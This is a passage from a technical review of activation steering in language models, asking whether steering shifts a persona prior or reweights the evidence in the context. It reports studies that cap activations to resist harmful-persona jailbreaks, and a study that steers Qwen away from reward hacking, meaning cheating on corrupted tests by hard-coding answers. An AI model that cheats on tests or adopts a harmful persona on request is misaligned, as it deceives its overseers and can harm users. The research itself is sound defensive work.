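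Chlon and colleagues traced much of the sensitivity to order to how models encode position. When they restarted the position numbers at each example, the variation between orders fell about 21-fold. They also copied the model's internal counts from one prompt into another, using a small set of directions that carried those counts. This restored 85% to 88% of the difference in the next prediction, while random directions restored none. By the standard of the register experiment, this shows that the counts influence an answer, but not that the model would keep updating from the edited counts.

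The newest results depend on whether a model can reason before it answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models an explicit prior over eight fictional protein classes, the probability of each experimental result and a series of observations. None of the five models tested computed the correct probabilities reliably without reasoning, but recent models came close to exact answers when they could reason first. Steering experiments usually read a single token with no reasoning beforehand, the condition in which these models did badly. The task is different, though, because the models worked from stated probabilities rather than picking up a pattern from examples.

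Filbry and colleagues also found that probabilities for related events often contradicted each other when they asked for them in separate conversations, and much less often within one conversation. So if a steered model's answers to related questions are inconsistent, they may have been inconsistent without steering too. Inconsistency also doesn't prove that there is no belief. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) treats whether a model's stated probabilities obey the rules of probability and whether they match its decisions as separate questions.

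The prior-shift account can survive without strict Bayesian updating. It needs the log-odds to be a sum of one part that depends on the context and another that depends on steering:

log-odds = f(context) + a · m

Steering will shift the log-odds by a · m even if the function f depends on the order of the examples or discounts old ones. The formula of Bigelow and colleagues already departs from Bayes' rule in how evidence grows, and they average over random sequences, which smooths out the effects of order.

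The account does lose the inference from this sum to a belief. If a Bayesian's prior for the persona changes, every prediction that depends on the persona must also change, by an amount that probability theory determines. If a model is only roughly Bayesian, researchers have to measure how much those predictions change. They could find how many in-context examples change the questionnaire answers as much as a given steering strength does. They could then compare the steered model with the model given those examples on something else, such as the advice it gives or its choices in a game. If steering and the examples change the same belief, they should change this other behavior by similar amounts.

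## Does steering disturb how a model reads its context?

The prior-shift account assumes that a steered model takes the same evidence from its prompt as an unsteered one. That may be wrong, because a model can use earlier tokens only through attention, and steering can change which tokens it attends to. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) found that steered models overlook facts stated in the prompt. These results are the strongest support for the evidence-weighting account, although they mostly concern a different steering method from the one in the persona experiment.

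### How an added vector moves attention

Each attention head computes a query from the current token and a key from every token it can attend to. Apart from a fixed scaling factor, the score of token j is the product of the two vectors:

score_j = q · k_j

The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights by raising e to each score and dividing each result by their sum, so the weights add up to 1. Each token also has a value, the vector of information it passes on, and the head's output is the weighted average of these values.

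Luo and colleagues mainly study query steering, which adds a vector r to the queries and leaves the keys and values alone. At strength m, the score becomes

score_j′ = q · k_j + m · (r · k_j)

The added amount depends on the token's key, so the ratio between the attention weights of tokens i and j changes by a factor of e^(m · r · (k_i − k_j)). Attention is unchanged only if r · k_j is equal across all tokens, because the softmax then cancels the added amount.

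Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the price in a maths problem. If steering lowers the price's attention score by 1 relative to every other token, that share falls to 60%. If it lowers the score by 2, the share falls to 35%.

Query steering doesn't change the values in the layer where it acts, so it can change a head's output there only by changing how much each token counts. In that layer, it therefore works by evidence weighting. An effect in a prompt without examples is consistent with this, because the head can still reweight the question and the system prompt.

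If we instead add a vector to the input from which a head computes its queries, keys and values, the keys change too. Luo and colleagues show that, for a given query, the change in the keys adds the same amount to every token's score. That amount cancels, so only the change in the query affects attention. But this holds only if every token receives the vector. Panickssery and colleagues steered only the tokens after the user's prompt, which changes only those tokens' keys. The derivation also omits rotary position encoding, which Llama models use to mark the order of tokens. Including it would make the added amount depend on a token's distance from the query token.

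### Attention leaves the tokens that matter

Luo and colleagues first recorded where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attends without steering, using 4,000 prompts from maths, instruction-following, everyday reasoning and reading tasks. In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a typical head's attention. The researchers call these the focus tokens and the rest the tail.

They then steered the queries towards power-seeking on the same kinds of prompts and measured how much attention moved from the focus tokens to the tail. They counted each head at each step of writing the answer as one case. At a strength of 4, at least a tenth of the head's attention left the focus tokens in 31% of cases, and at least a quarter did in 10%. The losses grew steadily with steering strength.

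Accuracy also fell. The table shows it as percentages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, is one of the behaviours the researchers steered. The other columns are ordinary ability tests. GSM8K has grade-school maths problems, ARC has science questions, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a text.

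| Steering | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | ARC | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 75.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 |
| Query steering | 66.1 | 22.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 76.8 | 14.0 | 25.0 | 27.5 |
| SKOP | 65.9 | 66.6 | 65.0 | 65.2 |

SKOP is a version of query steering that Luo and colleagues designed to prevent the harmful shifts in attention. The GSM8K scores come from only 100 test problems, but a drop of more than 50 points is far too large to be sampling error. How strongly the models were steered matters more than the sample size. Luo and colleagues chose the strength that worked best for each behaviour, without regard to accuracy, and applied query steering to every head in every layer. Bigelow and colleagues steered at one layer and kept their main analysis to strengths where the effect was still orderly, so their models may have lost much less accuracy.

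Some of the wrong answers look like failures to read the prompt. In one problem, Ashley's pizza delivery costs $15, and the model has to work out what she should pay with a tip of one fifth. The steered model replied that the cost of the pizza was not provided. In another, the model used a car's stated speed of 60 miles per hour to work out a second car's speed, then wrote a few sentences later that it didn't know the first car's speed.

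To see how common this was, Luo and colleagues steered the model towards power-seeking at a strength of 5 and checked its answers to the 100 maths problems. Answers wrongly stating that information was missing rose from 0% to 11%, while accuracy fell from 75% to 53%. This error can explain at most half of the 22-point drop. The other lost answers may be due to subtler misreading or to causes unrelated to the context.

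### One fact in a long prompt

The retrieval test better isolates how well a model reads its context. Luo and colleagues hid a fact in long, irrelevant text and asked the model for it at the end, while steering it to put its response in quotation marks. They made the steering vector from activations with and without an instruction to do so. Without steering, the model retrieved the fact almost every time, even in prompts of 16,000 tokens.

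| Retrieval accuracy (%) | 1K tokens | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Query steering | 99.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 | 81.7 | 72.6 |
| SKOP | 99.8 | 99.5 | 95.0 | 92.1 | 88.2 |

The steered model was nearly perfect up to 2,000 tokens but lost a quarter of its accuracy at 16,000, where it has to find the fact in more text. If steering had simply broken the model, it would also have failed on short prompts.

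The softmax can explain why prompt length matters. Suppose the fact's score is 9 above that of every other token. Among 1,000 other tokens, it gets 89% of the head's attention, and among 16,000 it gets 34%. If steering lowers the score by 1, the shares become 75% and 16%, so the fact loses about a sixth of its attention in the short prompt and more than half in the long one. In a real model many heads contribute and the scores vary, but the example shows that under rerouting the evidence weight could fall as the prompt grows instead of staying fixed.

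In-context examples would not necessarily suffer in the same way, because a hidden fact appears once, whereas 64 examples of a persona all point to the same conclusion. The model loses almost nothing if attention moves from one persona answer to another, but it does lose information if attention moves from the answers to punctuation and formatting. For example, a head whose attention to the answers falls from 80% to 60% passes on a quarter less information about the persona, however many examples there are. Luo and colleagues did not vary the number of examples, so their results don't show which of these happens or what the evidence weight would be.

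The long-context test also covers only one model and one formatting task. The formatting became less reliable as the prompts grew, so the longest prompts had both weaker steering and worse retrieval.

### Removing some of the rerouting, or all of it

If rerouting attention does the damage, one remedy is to prevent the rerouting. Luo and colleagues tried this by removing from the steering vector the directions in which keys differ most, so that steering changed all tokens' attention scores by roughly the same amount. Accuracy recovered, but the steering largely disappeared. Removing directions that accounted for only 20% of the variation in keys was enough to produce both effects. The loss of steering is expected, because query steering works only by changing how attention is distributed among tokens.

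SKOP (Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections) removes less of the steering vector. It finds the directions that separate the keys of focus tokens from those of tail tokens and deletes the vector's components along the main ones, but only in the 20% of heads where the vector would disturb attention most.

In a small example, two focus tokens have keys (3, 1) and (3, −1), a group of tail tokens has keys (0, 0), and the steering vector is (−1, 1). At m = 1, steering changes the focus scores by −2 and −4 and leaves the tail scores unchanged. If each focus token started with 40% of the attention, their combined share falls from 80% to 24%. The focus and tail keys differ mostly in the first entry, so SKOP sets that entry of the steering vector to zero, leaving (0, 1). The focus scores now change by +1 and −1. Attention moves from the second focus token to the first, and their combined share is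 86%. Removing every direction in which the keys differ would leave (0, 0), so there would be no steering.

SKOP kept over 95% of the steering effect in Llama and most of the accuracy. A control experiment showed that weaker steering alone did not explain the retained accuracy. The researchers shrank the vectors in the affected heads to their length under SKOP but kept their original direction. Average accuracy on HellaSwag and GSM8K was then 36.4%, compared with 62.6% for SKOP, although the steering scores were almost the same (64.5 with the shrunken vectors and 64.1 with SKOP).

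They also split the steering vector in those heads into the part SKOP keeps and the part it deletes, and applied each separately. The kept part produced 88% of the full vector's gain on TruthfulQA and 21% of its loss of accuracy. The deleted part produced 20% of the gain and 63% of the loss. So a model's failure to use facts in its prompt is mostly a side effect of query steering, and a developer can remove much of it while keeping the intended behaviour.

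Luo and colleagues suspect that the remaining steering effect comes from moving attention among the focus tokens, though they haven't ruled out other mechanisms. That would still change how much each piece of the context counts, so SKOP doesn't turn query steering into a prior shift. Its success means that steering can reweight evidence without making the model forget what is in its context.

### Steering the whole activation

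Contrastive activation addition lowered GSM8K accuracy even more than query steering did, but the analysis of attention doesn't explain that result. This method adds a vector to the whole activation, which changes queries, keys, values and the parts of each layer outside attention. Luo and colleagues leave this case to future work.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied the steering of one behaviour, refusing requests, in three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They saved each model's attention weights from a run without steering, then fixed attention to those weights in a run with steering. This reduced the success of steering by only 8.83% on average, so steering this behaviour hardly requires changing what the model attends to. Holding the value vectors to their unsteered state instead reduced success by 64%.

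Their derivation shows that adding the same vector to every token's activation changes every token's value by a shared vector, apart from a rescaling step. Attention weights add up to 1, so the head's average also changes by that shared vector, however the weights are distributed across tokens. The prior-shift account requires something close to this, a shift in a fixed direction that doesn't depend on what the context contains.

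The rescaling also happens before each attention layer. When steering lengthens the activations, the rescaling shrinks the original tokens' contribution, so evidence in the context could have less influence even if the model's attention to it stayed the same. It also shrinks the added steering vector by an amount that varies between prompts.

The results of Cheng and colleagues are also compatible with steering making a model worse at reading its context. They show that steering can cause refusal without rerouting attention, but it may still disturb attention. A vector could cause refusals through its effect on the attention values, while its effect on the queries makes the model miss a number in a maths problem. Their experiment would hardly detect such errors, because refusing a request depends on its general subject.

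### Does every input shift by the same amount?

Steering affects individual inputs differently, whereas a pure prior shift would add the same a · m to the log-odds on every input. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper by Braun and colleagues, compared vectors built from several types of prompt and evaluated each on 500 questions per behaviour. All the vectors moved the average in the intended direction, but 29% to 43% of individual questions moved the opposite way, rising to about half for the six behaviours that responded worst.

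A ceiling can't explain these reversals. The researchers measured the difference between the model's raw scores for the two answers, which is the log-odds of one answer against the other and has no upper limit. Even if they had measured probabilities, a ceiling could shrink a shift but couldn't reverse it.

Steering could cause reversals by reducing the weight a model gives to evidence. Suppose the prior log-odds are zero and two questions have log-odds of 4 and −4 before steering. Halving the weight on the evidence changes these to 2 and −2, so the first falls and the second rises. If this were the main cause of reversals, the direction of each shift would depend on which answer the question and its context favoured before steering.

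*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* traces much of the variation between questions to the format of the answer, such as which option showed the desired behaviour, even though the researchers had balanced the formats when they built the vectors. An output bias could produce the reversals. If steering adds 1 to the log-odds of a behaviour and 2 to those of "Yes", questions where "Yes" shows the behaviour move by +3 and the others by −1. In a balanced set, half the inputs then move the wrong way, even though the shift towards the behaviour is the same for all of them and steering hasn't reduced the weight of any evidence.

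Format explains only some of the variation in how reliably steering works. Braun found that steering is more reliable when the activation differences used to build the vector point in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour are well separated along the vector. He concludes that a single straight direction is often too simple to describe a behaviour. If the right direction varies with the prompt, *a* varies too, and the additive formula holds at best for averages.

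Studies that count successes can exaggerate this variation. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) classifies the prompts where steering failed to make the target the model's top prediction. In the most common type, which made up 30% to 90% of failures depending on the task, the prompt's activation already pointed away from the steering direction. A constant shift would also produce such failures. For example, adding 4 to the target's log-odds makes it likely if they start at −2 but not if they start at −6. In another 10% to 27% of failures, small changes to the activations had large, erratic effects on the output, but steering had almost none. These failures are better evidence that *a* itself differs between inputs.

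Variation in the shift's size across prompts is not enough to choose between the two accounts, because a prior shift can also vary from prompt to prompt, as long as its size doesn't depend on the evidence.

### A study in which steering lost the order of items

When someone says that some pets like the sun, listeners usually infer that not all do. Linguists call this inference a scalar implicature, and its strength depends on the words. "Some" strongly suggests "not all", but "warm" only weakly suggests "not hot". *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (Cho, 2026) tested whether steering preserves these differences, using 121 word pairs and four open-weight models.

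Cho built a vector from the difference between sentences with the implied meaning ("not all pets") and sentences with the stronger term ("all pets"). Adding it at one fixed strength made the implied meaning much more common in every model. But how strongly a word favoured that meaning before steering was almost unrelated to how strongly it did so afterwards (the rank correlation was between −0.02 and 0.05).

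If steering shifts the prior by adding the same amount to every item's log-odds, the items must stay in their original order. A steered model with no trace of that order seems at first to contradict this account, and to have stopped using the information that distinguishes one word from another.

Floor and ceiling effects are a simpler explanation. The implied meaning was rare before steering and very common after it. Two items that start at log-odds of −4 and −3 (1.8% and 4.7%) would rise to 98.2% and 99.3% after a shift of +8. Their order would stay the same, but with 100 sentences per item, the expected difference after steering would be only about one sentence. With 121 items in such a narrow range, chance would determine much of the ranking. The ranking before steering would be noisy for the same reason.

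Cho also tried graded steering, which means steering more strongly for words that people interpret more strongly. This gave correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 with the original order. Cho takes this as a sign that the models represent the differences between words. But some correlation could also return because graded steering builds part of the human ordering into the steering strengths, or because it moves fewer items to the ceiling.

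A more basic problem is that Cho's measurements can't show that steering changes how a model reads its context. Cho extracted the activations, added the vector to them outside the model, and checked whether the result was more similar to the activation for "not all" or for "all". The steered activations never passed through later layers, and no model answered a question.

### Misreading or general damage?

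Lower accuracy is evidence that a steered model weighs its context differently only if the model has become worse specifically at using context, since steering can also make it worse at everything. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in their simplified model, small amounts of steering raise prediction error in proportion to the square of the steering strength. A perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible error, so any push away from it increases error. Their model has no attention layers, so we should expect some loss of accuracy even when steering doesn't interfere with how a model reads its context. In real language models, they also found that error rose as the steering strength m moved away from zero in either direction.

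The total probability of the two valid answers, which Xu and colleagues use to detect damage, helps to tell these cases apart. They write the probability of each answer as a product:

P(answer) = utility × preference

Utility is that total, and preference is the probability that a valid answer is the one showing the behaviour. The ratio of the two answers' probabilities depends only on preference. Suppose the persona's answer has a probability of 0.90 and the opposite answer 0.08. If steering changes these to 0.45 and 0.04, utility drops from 98% to 49%, but preference is unchanged because the log-odds between the answers stay at 2.42.

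In a "Yes" or "No" questionnaire, a drop in utility therefore suggests general damage. The factorisation assumes that steering affects the validity of both answers equally. Strong steering could violate this assumption, for instance by making one of the two words more common everywhere.

Utility is less informative in a maths problem, because a model that overlooks the price of a pizza and one that has lost the ability to multiply both give a low probability to every correct answer, whatever the answer's tone. Researchers could distinguish these failures by comparing the model's performance on problems whose numbers are in the prompt with its performance on similarly difficult questions that it can answer from its training.

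By this standard, the results of Luo and colleagues are mixed. The hidden-fact test suggests misreading, because the model did well until the prompt became long. The ARC and HellaSwag results suggest general damage more than misreading, because the prompts are short and contrastive activation addition lowered both scores to near the 25% expected from guessing among four options. At high strengths of query steering, average accuracy for two behaviours dropped to nearly zero, which is lower than a model would score if it misjudged the evidence but still picked one of the options.

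The distinction between misreading the context and general damage is also less sharp for query steering, because all the harm it does comes from changing attention. If enough heads attend to the wrong tokens, the model's output may stop following from the question, the instructions and its own unfinished sentence, so misreading can itself cause general damage.

The persona experiment could show whether any of this applies to ordinary steering vectors. Researchers could steer the model away from a persona at several example counts, once normally and once with attention held to its unsteered weights, as Cheng and colleagues did. If steering flattens the rise in log-odds and holding attention fixed restores it, steering has reduced the weight of the examples by rerouting attention. If the rise stays flat with attention fixed while utility remains high, the cause is something else, perhaps the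 rescaling of activations. If steering never flattens the rise, the model still learns from its examples as before, even if steering affects its performance on maths problems.

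## Does the answer depend on the kind of steering?

A developer can steer a model by adding a vector to an activation, or by shrinking, deleting or capping what the activation already contains along a direction. The direction can represent a persona, but several groups have also steered along directions that they expected to control how much a model relies on its context. The type of edit and the choice of direction can both affect whether steering acts on the prior or on the evidence.

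### Four edits to one coordinate

Suppose a model reads a persona's log-odds from a single number s, the activation's coordinate along the persona's direction. This is the linear readout behind the prior-shift account. With s measured in units of log-odds,

log-odds = s + c

where c is a constant that the edit doesn't touch. In the worked example, the unsteered log-odds are −4 + √N. If the coordinate holds all of this and c is zero, the four edits give these log-odds:

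| Edit to s | No examples | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Add −4 | −8 | −4 | 0 | 8 |
| Multiply by 0.5 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Remove (set to 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cap at −1 | −4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Adding a constant to the coordinate shifts the prior. Multiplying the coordinate by a factor below one shrinks the prior and the evidence together, so the persona still reaches 50% probability at 16 examples, but the other probabilities move closer to 50%. With no examples, the persona's probability rises from 1.8% to 12%, and with 64 it falls from 98% to 88%. Removing the coordinate also removes the information it held from the context, so the probability is 50% for any number of examples.

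The cap has no effect until the ninth example. After that, the probability stays at 27% no matter how many examples follow, so there is no crossover point. Neither a prior shift nor a reduced evidence weight that stays above zero can do this. Evidence beyond the cap still offsets contrary evidence, though. After 64 examples, the coordinate would be 4 without the cap. Contrary examples worth −4 would bring it to 0, which is still above the cap, so the probability would stay at 27%.

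Multiplying and removing the coordinate have different effects than before if the prior is stored elsewhere. If c is −4 and the coordinate holds only the evidence, √N, then halving s gives −4 + 0.5 · √N, which exactly halves the weight of the evidence. Removing s leaves the model at its prior of 1.8%. Adding gives the same results as before, and so does a cap set at s = 3 to keep the same limit on the log-odds. Anyone who scales a coordinate therefore needs to know which of its values is neutral.

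All this follows algebraically from an assumption, and it fails if the model also represents the persona elsewhere. Suppose the log-odds are the sum of two coordinates that each start at −2 and gain 0.5 · √N, and we cap only one of them, at −0.5. From nine examples on, the log-odds are −2.5 + 0.5 · √N. The cap was supposed to prevent the crossover, but it only delays it from 16 examples to 25.

### Capping the Assistant Axis

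In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a cap to keep chat models in their default persona. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as a consultant or a ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is the average activation in the default persona minus the average over the roles that the model fully adopted.

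Their edit, activation capping, changes an activation h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, pointing towards the Assistant, and τ is a threshold. If the coordinate h · v is below τ, the edit raises it to τ; otherwise the edit changes nothing. Despite the name, this sets a minimum on the coordinate, which limits drift away from the Assistant. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the coordinates in their recorded answers, which is about the average for default answers.

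They tested Qwen and Llama on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that tell the model to adopt a harmful persona. Capping activations in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60%. Overall scores did not fall on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and the threshold by comparing settings on these same tests, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

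Without steering, such jailbreaks worked 65% to 88% of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a jailbreak. A 60% reduction leaves roughly a quarter to a third of them working. This suggests that harmful replies depend on more than this coordinate, since holding it in the Assistant's usual range should otherwise have removed nearly all of them. The axis measures distance from the Assistant, and characters at the same distance can differ in how harmful they are. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far away, but the demon gives more harmful replies.

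The context also still affects the answer by other routes. In one jailbreak, Qwen was told to broker inside information. With capping, it still took on the role but refused the requests or suggested ethical alternatives. Lu and colleagues also had to cap several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect, as we would expect if later layers can recover the persona from the prompt. They think one linear direction probably doesn't fully capture the persona.

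In *ContextEcho* (2026), long coding sessions moved Qwen 3 32B away from the Assistant along the same axis. Adding a vector at layer 32 restored the model's position on the axis, more so at higher strengths, but a judge's score of its behaviour didn't recover. The edit covered only one layer, so the failure may be due to where the vector was added as much as to the axis itself.

The threshold also depends on the data used to set it. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, recomputed the axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Its cosine similarity to the English axis, where 1 means the same direction, ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. In all 30 other languages, the model's default state fell below the English threshold. An English cap would therefore intervene during normal replies in those languages, most strongly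 in languages with little training text. If nearly every activation is below the threshold, the cap holds the coordinate along the axis at a fixed value, and evidence in either direction no longer changes it. Yoo and colleagues measured where the default states lie but did not test how the model behaves under such a cap.

### Adding and capping along the same direction

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, compared adding and capping directly. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with corrupted tests that it could pass only by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected answers. The steering direction ran from reasoning in which the model declined to cheat towards reasoning in which it cheated. Capping here means lowering the activation's coordinate along this direction whenever it exceeds a threshold.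 The researchers also ran the original, solvable tasks to check whether the model had lost ability.

| Edit at layer 35 | Cheated on corrupted tasks | Solved original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 75% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 77% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 73% |
| Add −2 | 3% | 72% |
| Add −8 | 0% | 70% |

Both edits nearly eliminated cheating. Each percentage comes from 60 runs, so a 3-point difference is two runs, and the table doesn't show that either edit is better. Setting a minimum along a second direction, towards reasoning that cited written rules against cheating, worked less well than adding along it. At its highest threshold, the minimum left cheating in 10% of runs, compared with 3% for adding.

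A loose cap leaves most activations alone, which is the usual argument for capping. But as the threshold falls from 0 to −16, the cap changes more tokens by larger amounts, and in the limit it holds the coordinate at a constant value, which removes any effect the context had on it. Meek and colleagues sort steering methods in a similar way, by how much the edit depends on the current activation. Adding a fixed vector makes the same edit whatever the activation is, while directional ablation, which removes a coordinate, makes an edit proportional to that coordinate's value.

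None of these capping studies increased the evidence for a persona step by step, so the plateau in the algebra remains untested.

### A direction that chooses between context and memory

Adding a constant shifts the prior only if later layers add the coordinate to the log-odds. Suppose instead that they use a coordinate q to decide how much the context counts:

log-odds = b + q · √N

When q is 1, this is the unsteered model. Adding −0.5 to q halves the evidence weight without changing the prior. So the same edit can change either the prior or the evidence weight, depending on how the model uses the direction.

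Minder, Du and colleagues looked for a direction of this kind in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024). Each of their prompts contains a false statement such as "Paris is in England", a question such as "Where is Paris?", and an instruction either to ignore the context or to rely on it alone. The correct answer is France if the model is told to ignore the context and England if it is told to rely on it. A model gets credit for an item only if it answers correctly under both instructions.

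They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this task and then copied attention outputs between prompts that differed only in the instruction. Copying those from layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. The answers appeared in later layers, where layer 24 was important, so the model seems to choose a source before it retrieves the answer.

Next, they trained a single direction at layer 16 so that swapping the coordinate along it would switch the model's source between the context and stored knowledge. Finally, they deleted the instruction from the prompt and replaced the existing coordinate with a fixed value, 6 for the context and −6 for stored knowledge. The model answered correctly under both settings for 83% of items, compared with 95% when it received written instructions.

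The direction also worked in models without the fine-tuning. In the ordinary instruction-tuned model, it reached 73%, well above written instructions. In the base model, which has no instruction training, it scored 0% by itself but beat written instructions when the prompt included ten worked examples. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

A fixed preference for one answer can't explain this, because the context gives a different wrong answer in each item. But each item has only one false context, so the result could come from either a lower weight on evidence or a constant penalty on whatever the context states.

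### More contexts, same direction

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the numbers for such a test in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, although they ran it to check robustness. Their vector is the average activation for a question alone minus the average for the same question after a conflicting passage. Adding it at the last token favours stored knowledge, and subtracting it favours the context. The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered from each source as the number of contexts grew. Each gap is the difference between the steered and unsteered percentages when both are converted to log-odds.

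| Contexts | Stored answer: unsteered → steered towards it | Gap | Context's answer: unsteered → steered towards it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.7 → 56.8 | 0.95 | 49.4 → 55.5 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 30.5 → 55.2 | 1.03 | 54.2 → 58.1 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 25.4 → 53.6 | 1.22 | 61.8 → 62.4 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 17.1 → 47.9 | 1.49 | 73.5 → 74.8 | 0.07 |

If steering only shifted the prior, the gap in log-odds between the steered and unsteered model would stay constant as contexts were added. When steering favoured stored knowledge, the gap grew by more than half between one context and eight. Adding those contexts lowered the log-odds of the stored answer by 0.90 without steering but by only 0.36 with it, as if the extra contexts had kept 40% of their weight. This is some of the most direct evidence that adding a vector can reduce how much weight a model gives its context.

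If steering in the other direction raised the evidence weight, its gap should also have grown with more contexts, but it shrank almost to nothing. So steering along this direction doesn't simply raise or lower the evidence weight. The figures are also shares of questions rather than average log-odds, and differences between questions can flatten a curve of shares.

Steering also had an effect when there was no conflicting context to discount. The vector that favours stored knowledge lowered accuracy to between 81% and 98% on four sets of questions that the model had answered perfectly. If steering only changed how the model weighs its context, accuracy would have stayed the same.

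The direction carried over to other tasks. On questions with deliberately false documents, where the answer in the documents counts as correct, steering towards the context raised Llama's score from 62% to 82%. On a harder set with long and partly irrelevant documents, the score rose only from 23.7% to 25.8%. Steering between sources also had modest success in code generation. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) reports an average success rate of 0.126 for an 8-billion-parameter model steered with directions learned from ordinary questions.

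A general push towards the context also has a practical drawback. *TASK Memory* (2026) points out that a note stored by an assistant is relevant to some requests but not others, and the push makes the model follow the note even when it is irrelevant. The paper's method chooses for each note and request whether to steer towards using the note or away from it.

### Do unsteered models use these directions?

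Steering along a direction can change whether a model answers from its context or its memory, even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to choose between them. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested this by varying how reliable a false claim sounds. A prompt says either that the grass is "definitely" purple or that there is an unverified rumour that it is. A good reasoner should give the first claim more weight, so changing the wording is a natural way to vary the weight of the evidence.

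One study found a direction for authority in prompts where the context was true, then swapped the coordinates along it between confident and doubtful prompts at eight layers. The reported effect was 30% to 68% of the difference in how often three models followed the context, but this figure adds the effects of swapping both ways, so a complete swap would score 200%. On average, each swap recovered about 15% to 34% of the difference. Swapping along random directions recovered almost nothing. The models do use this direction, but most of the effect of authority must depend on other parts of the computation.

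The direction was also partly specific to the task. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from colour questions scored 9% on the same measure, compared with 57% for one learned from the material questions. In a third test, on facts about countries and US states, the researchers could read authority almost perfectly from the activations using a direction from the other task. But editing that direction at any single layer had an effect of less than 4 percentage points, while authority itself made a difference of 45 to 49 points. These results count against Minder and colleagues' suggestion that one fundamental direction controls the choice between context and memory.

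A model may also have to weigh passages in its context against each other. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models favour whichever passage comes first. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct summarised passages about different things with the same name, the first passage accounted for 69% of the measured influence on the summary. Steering towards the average of the activations from reading each passage alone made summaries more balanced and improved accuracy on reasoning questions. Steering may have changed how much weight the model gave each passage, but the average also contains information from the neglected passages, so steering could be supplying that evidence a second time.

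### A sensitivity vector that shifts the prior

People judge rule-breaking more leniently when it would save their own child than when it would save a stranger. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models for such effects, using two versions of each moral dilemma. One version is plain, and the other adds a detail about the consequences, the victims' suffering or a personal relationship. Nearly all the models chose to break the rule more often when the detail was present.

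The researchers then tried to control this sensitivity in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They subtracted the activation for each plain dilemma from that for its detailed version, and averaged the differences, giving more weight to dilemmas where the detail had made rule-breaking more likely. They added the vector at every token with strengths from −5 to 5, rescaled the activations to their original length, and tested it on 32 new scenarios. For each kind of detail, they fitted

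change in P(break the rule) = β₀ + β₁ · m

The change is relative to the unsteered plain dilemma, and the regression gives each scenario its own starting level. Each unit of steering strength raised the probability of rule-breaking by 2.2 percentage points for consequences, 2.6 for suffering and 1.7 for relationships. Strong negative steering cancelled the average effect of the detail, and the researchers conclude that they can control contextual sensitivity.

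However, they also applied the vectors to the plain dilemmas as a control. There the slopes were 2.5, 2.8 and 2.0 points, at least as large, although the prompts contained no detail to be sensitive to. If we compare detailed and plain dilemmas under the same steering, the fitted lines give these effects of the detail, in percentage points:

| Added detail | m = −5 | m = 0 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
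| Consequences | 11.0 | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| Suffering | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Relationship | 7.8 | 6.3 | 4.8 |

The detail's effect was slightly larger under steering meant to mute it and slightly smaller under steering meant to amplify it. These changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the slopes, and the analysis uses probabilities rather than log-odds. But there is no sign that the vector raises the weight of the detail. It acts as a general shift towards rule-breaking, which is unsurprising because the averaging favoured cases where rule-breaking had increased.

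Steering lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points on average across three benchmarks of knowledge, language and ethics. Some losses were larger; for example, at m = −5, the vector for suffering lowered accuracy on everyday moral judgements from 70.8% to 58.6%. The steering results come from one model.

### What the edit, the direction and the site each decide

The form of the edit answers the question only when steering overwrites the activation's coordinate along the steering direction. Removing that coordinate or fixing its value discards whatever the context contributed to it, regardless of what the direction represents. Capping the coordinate discards only the contribution beyond the threshold. Some jailbreaks still work under capping, so overwriting the coordinate doesn't guarantee that the context stops affecting the model's behaviour.

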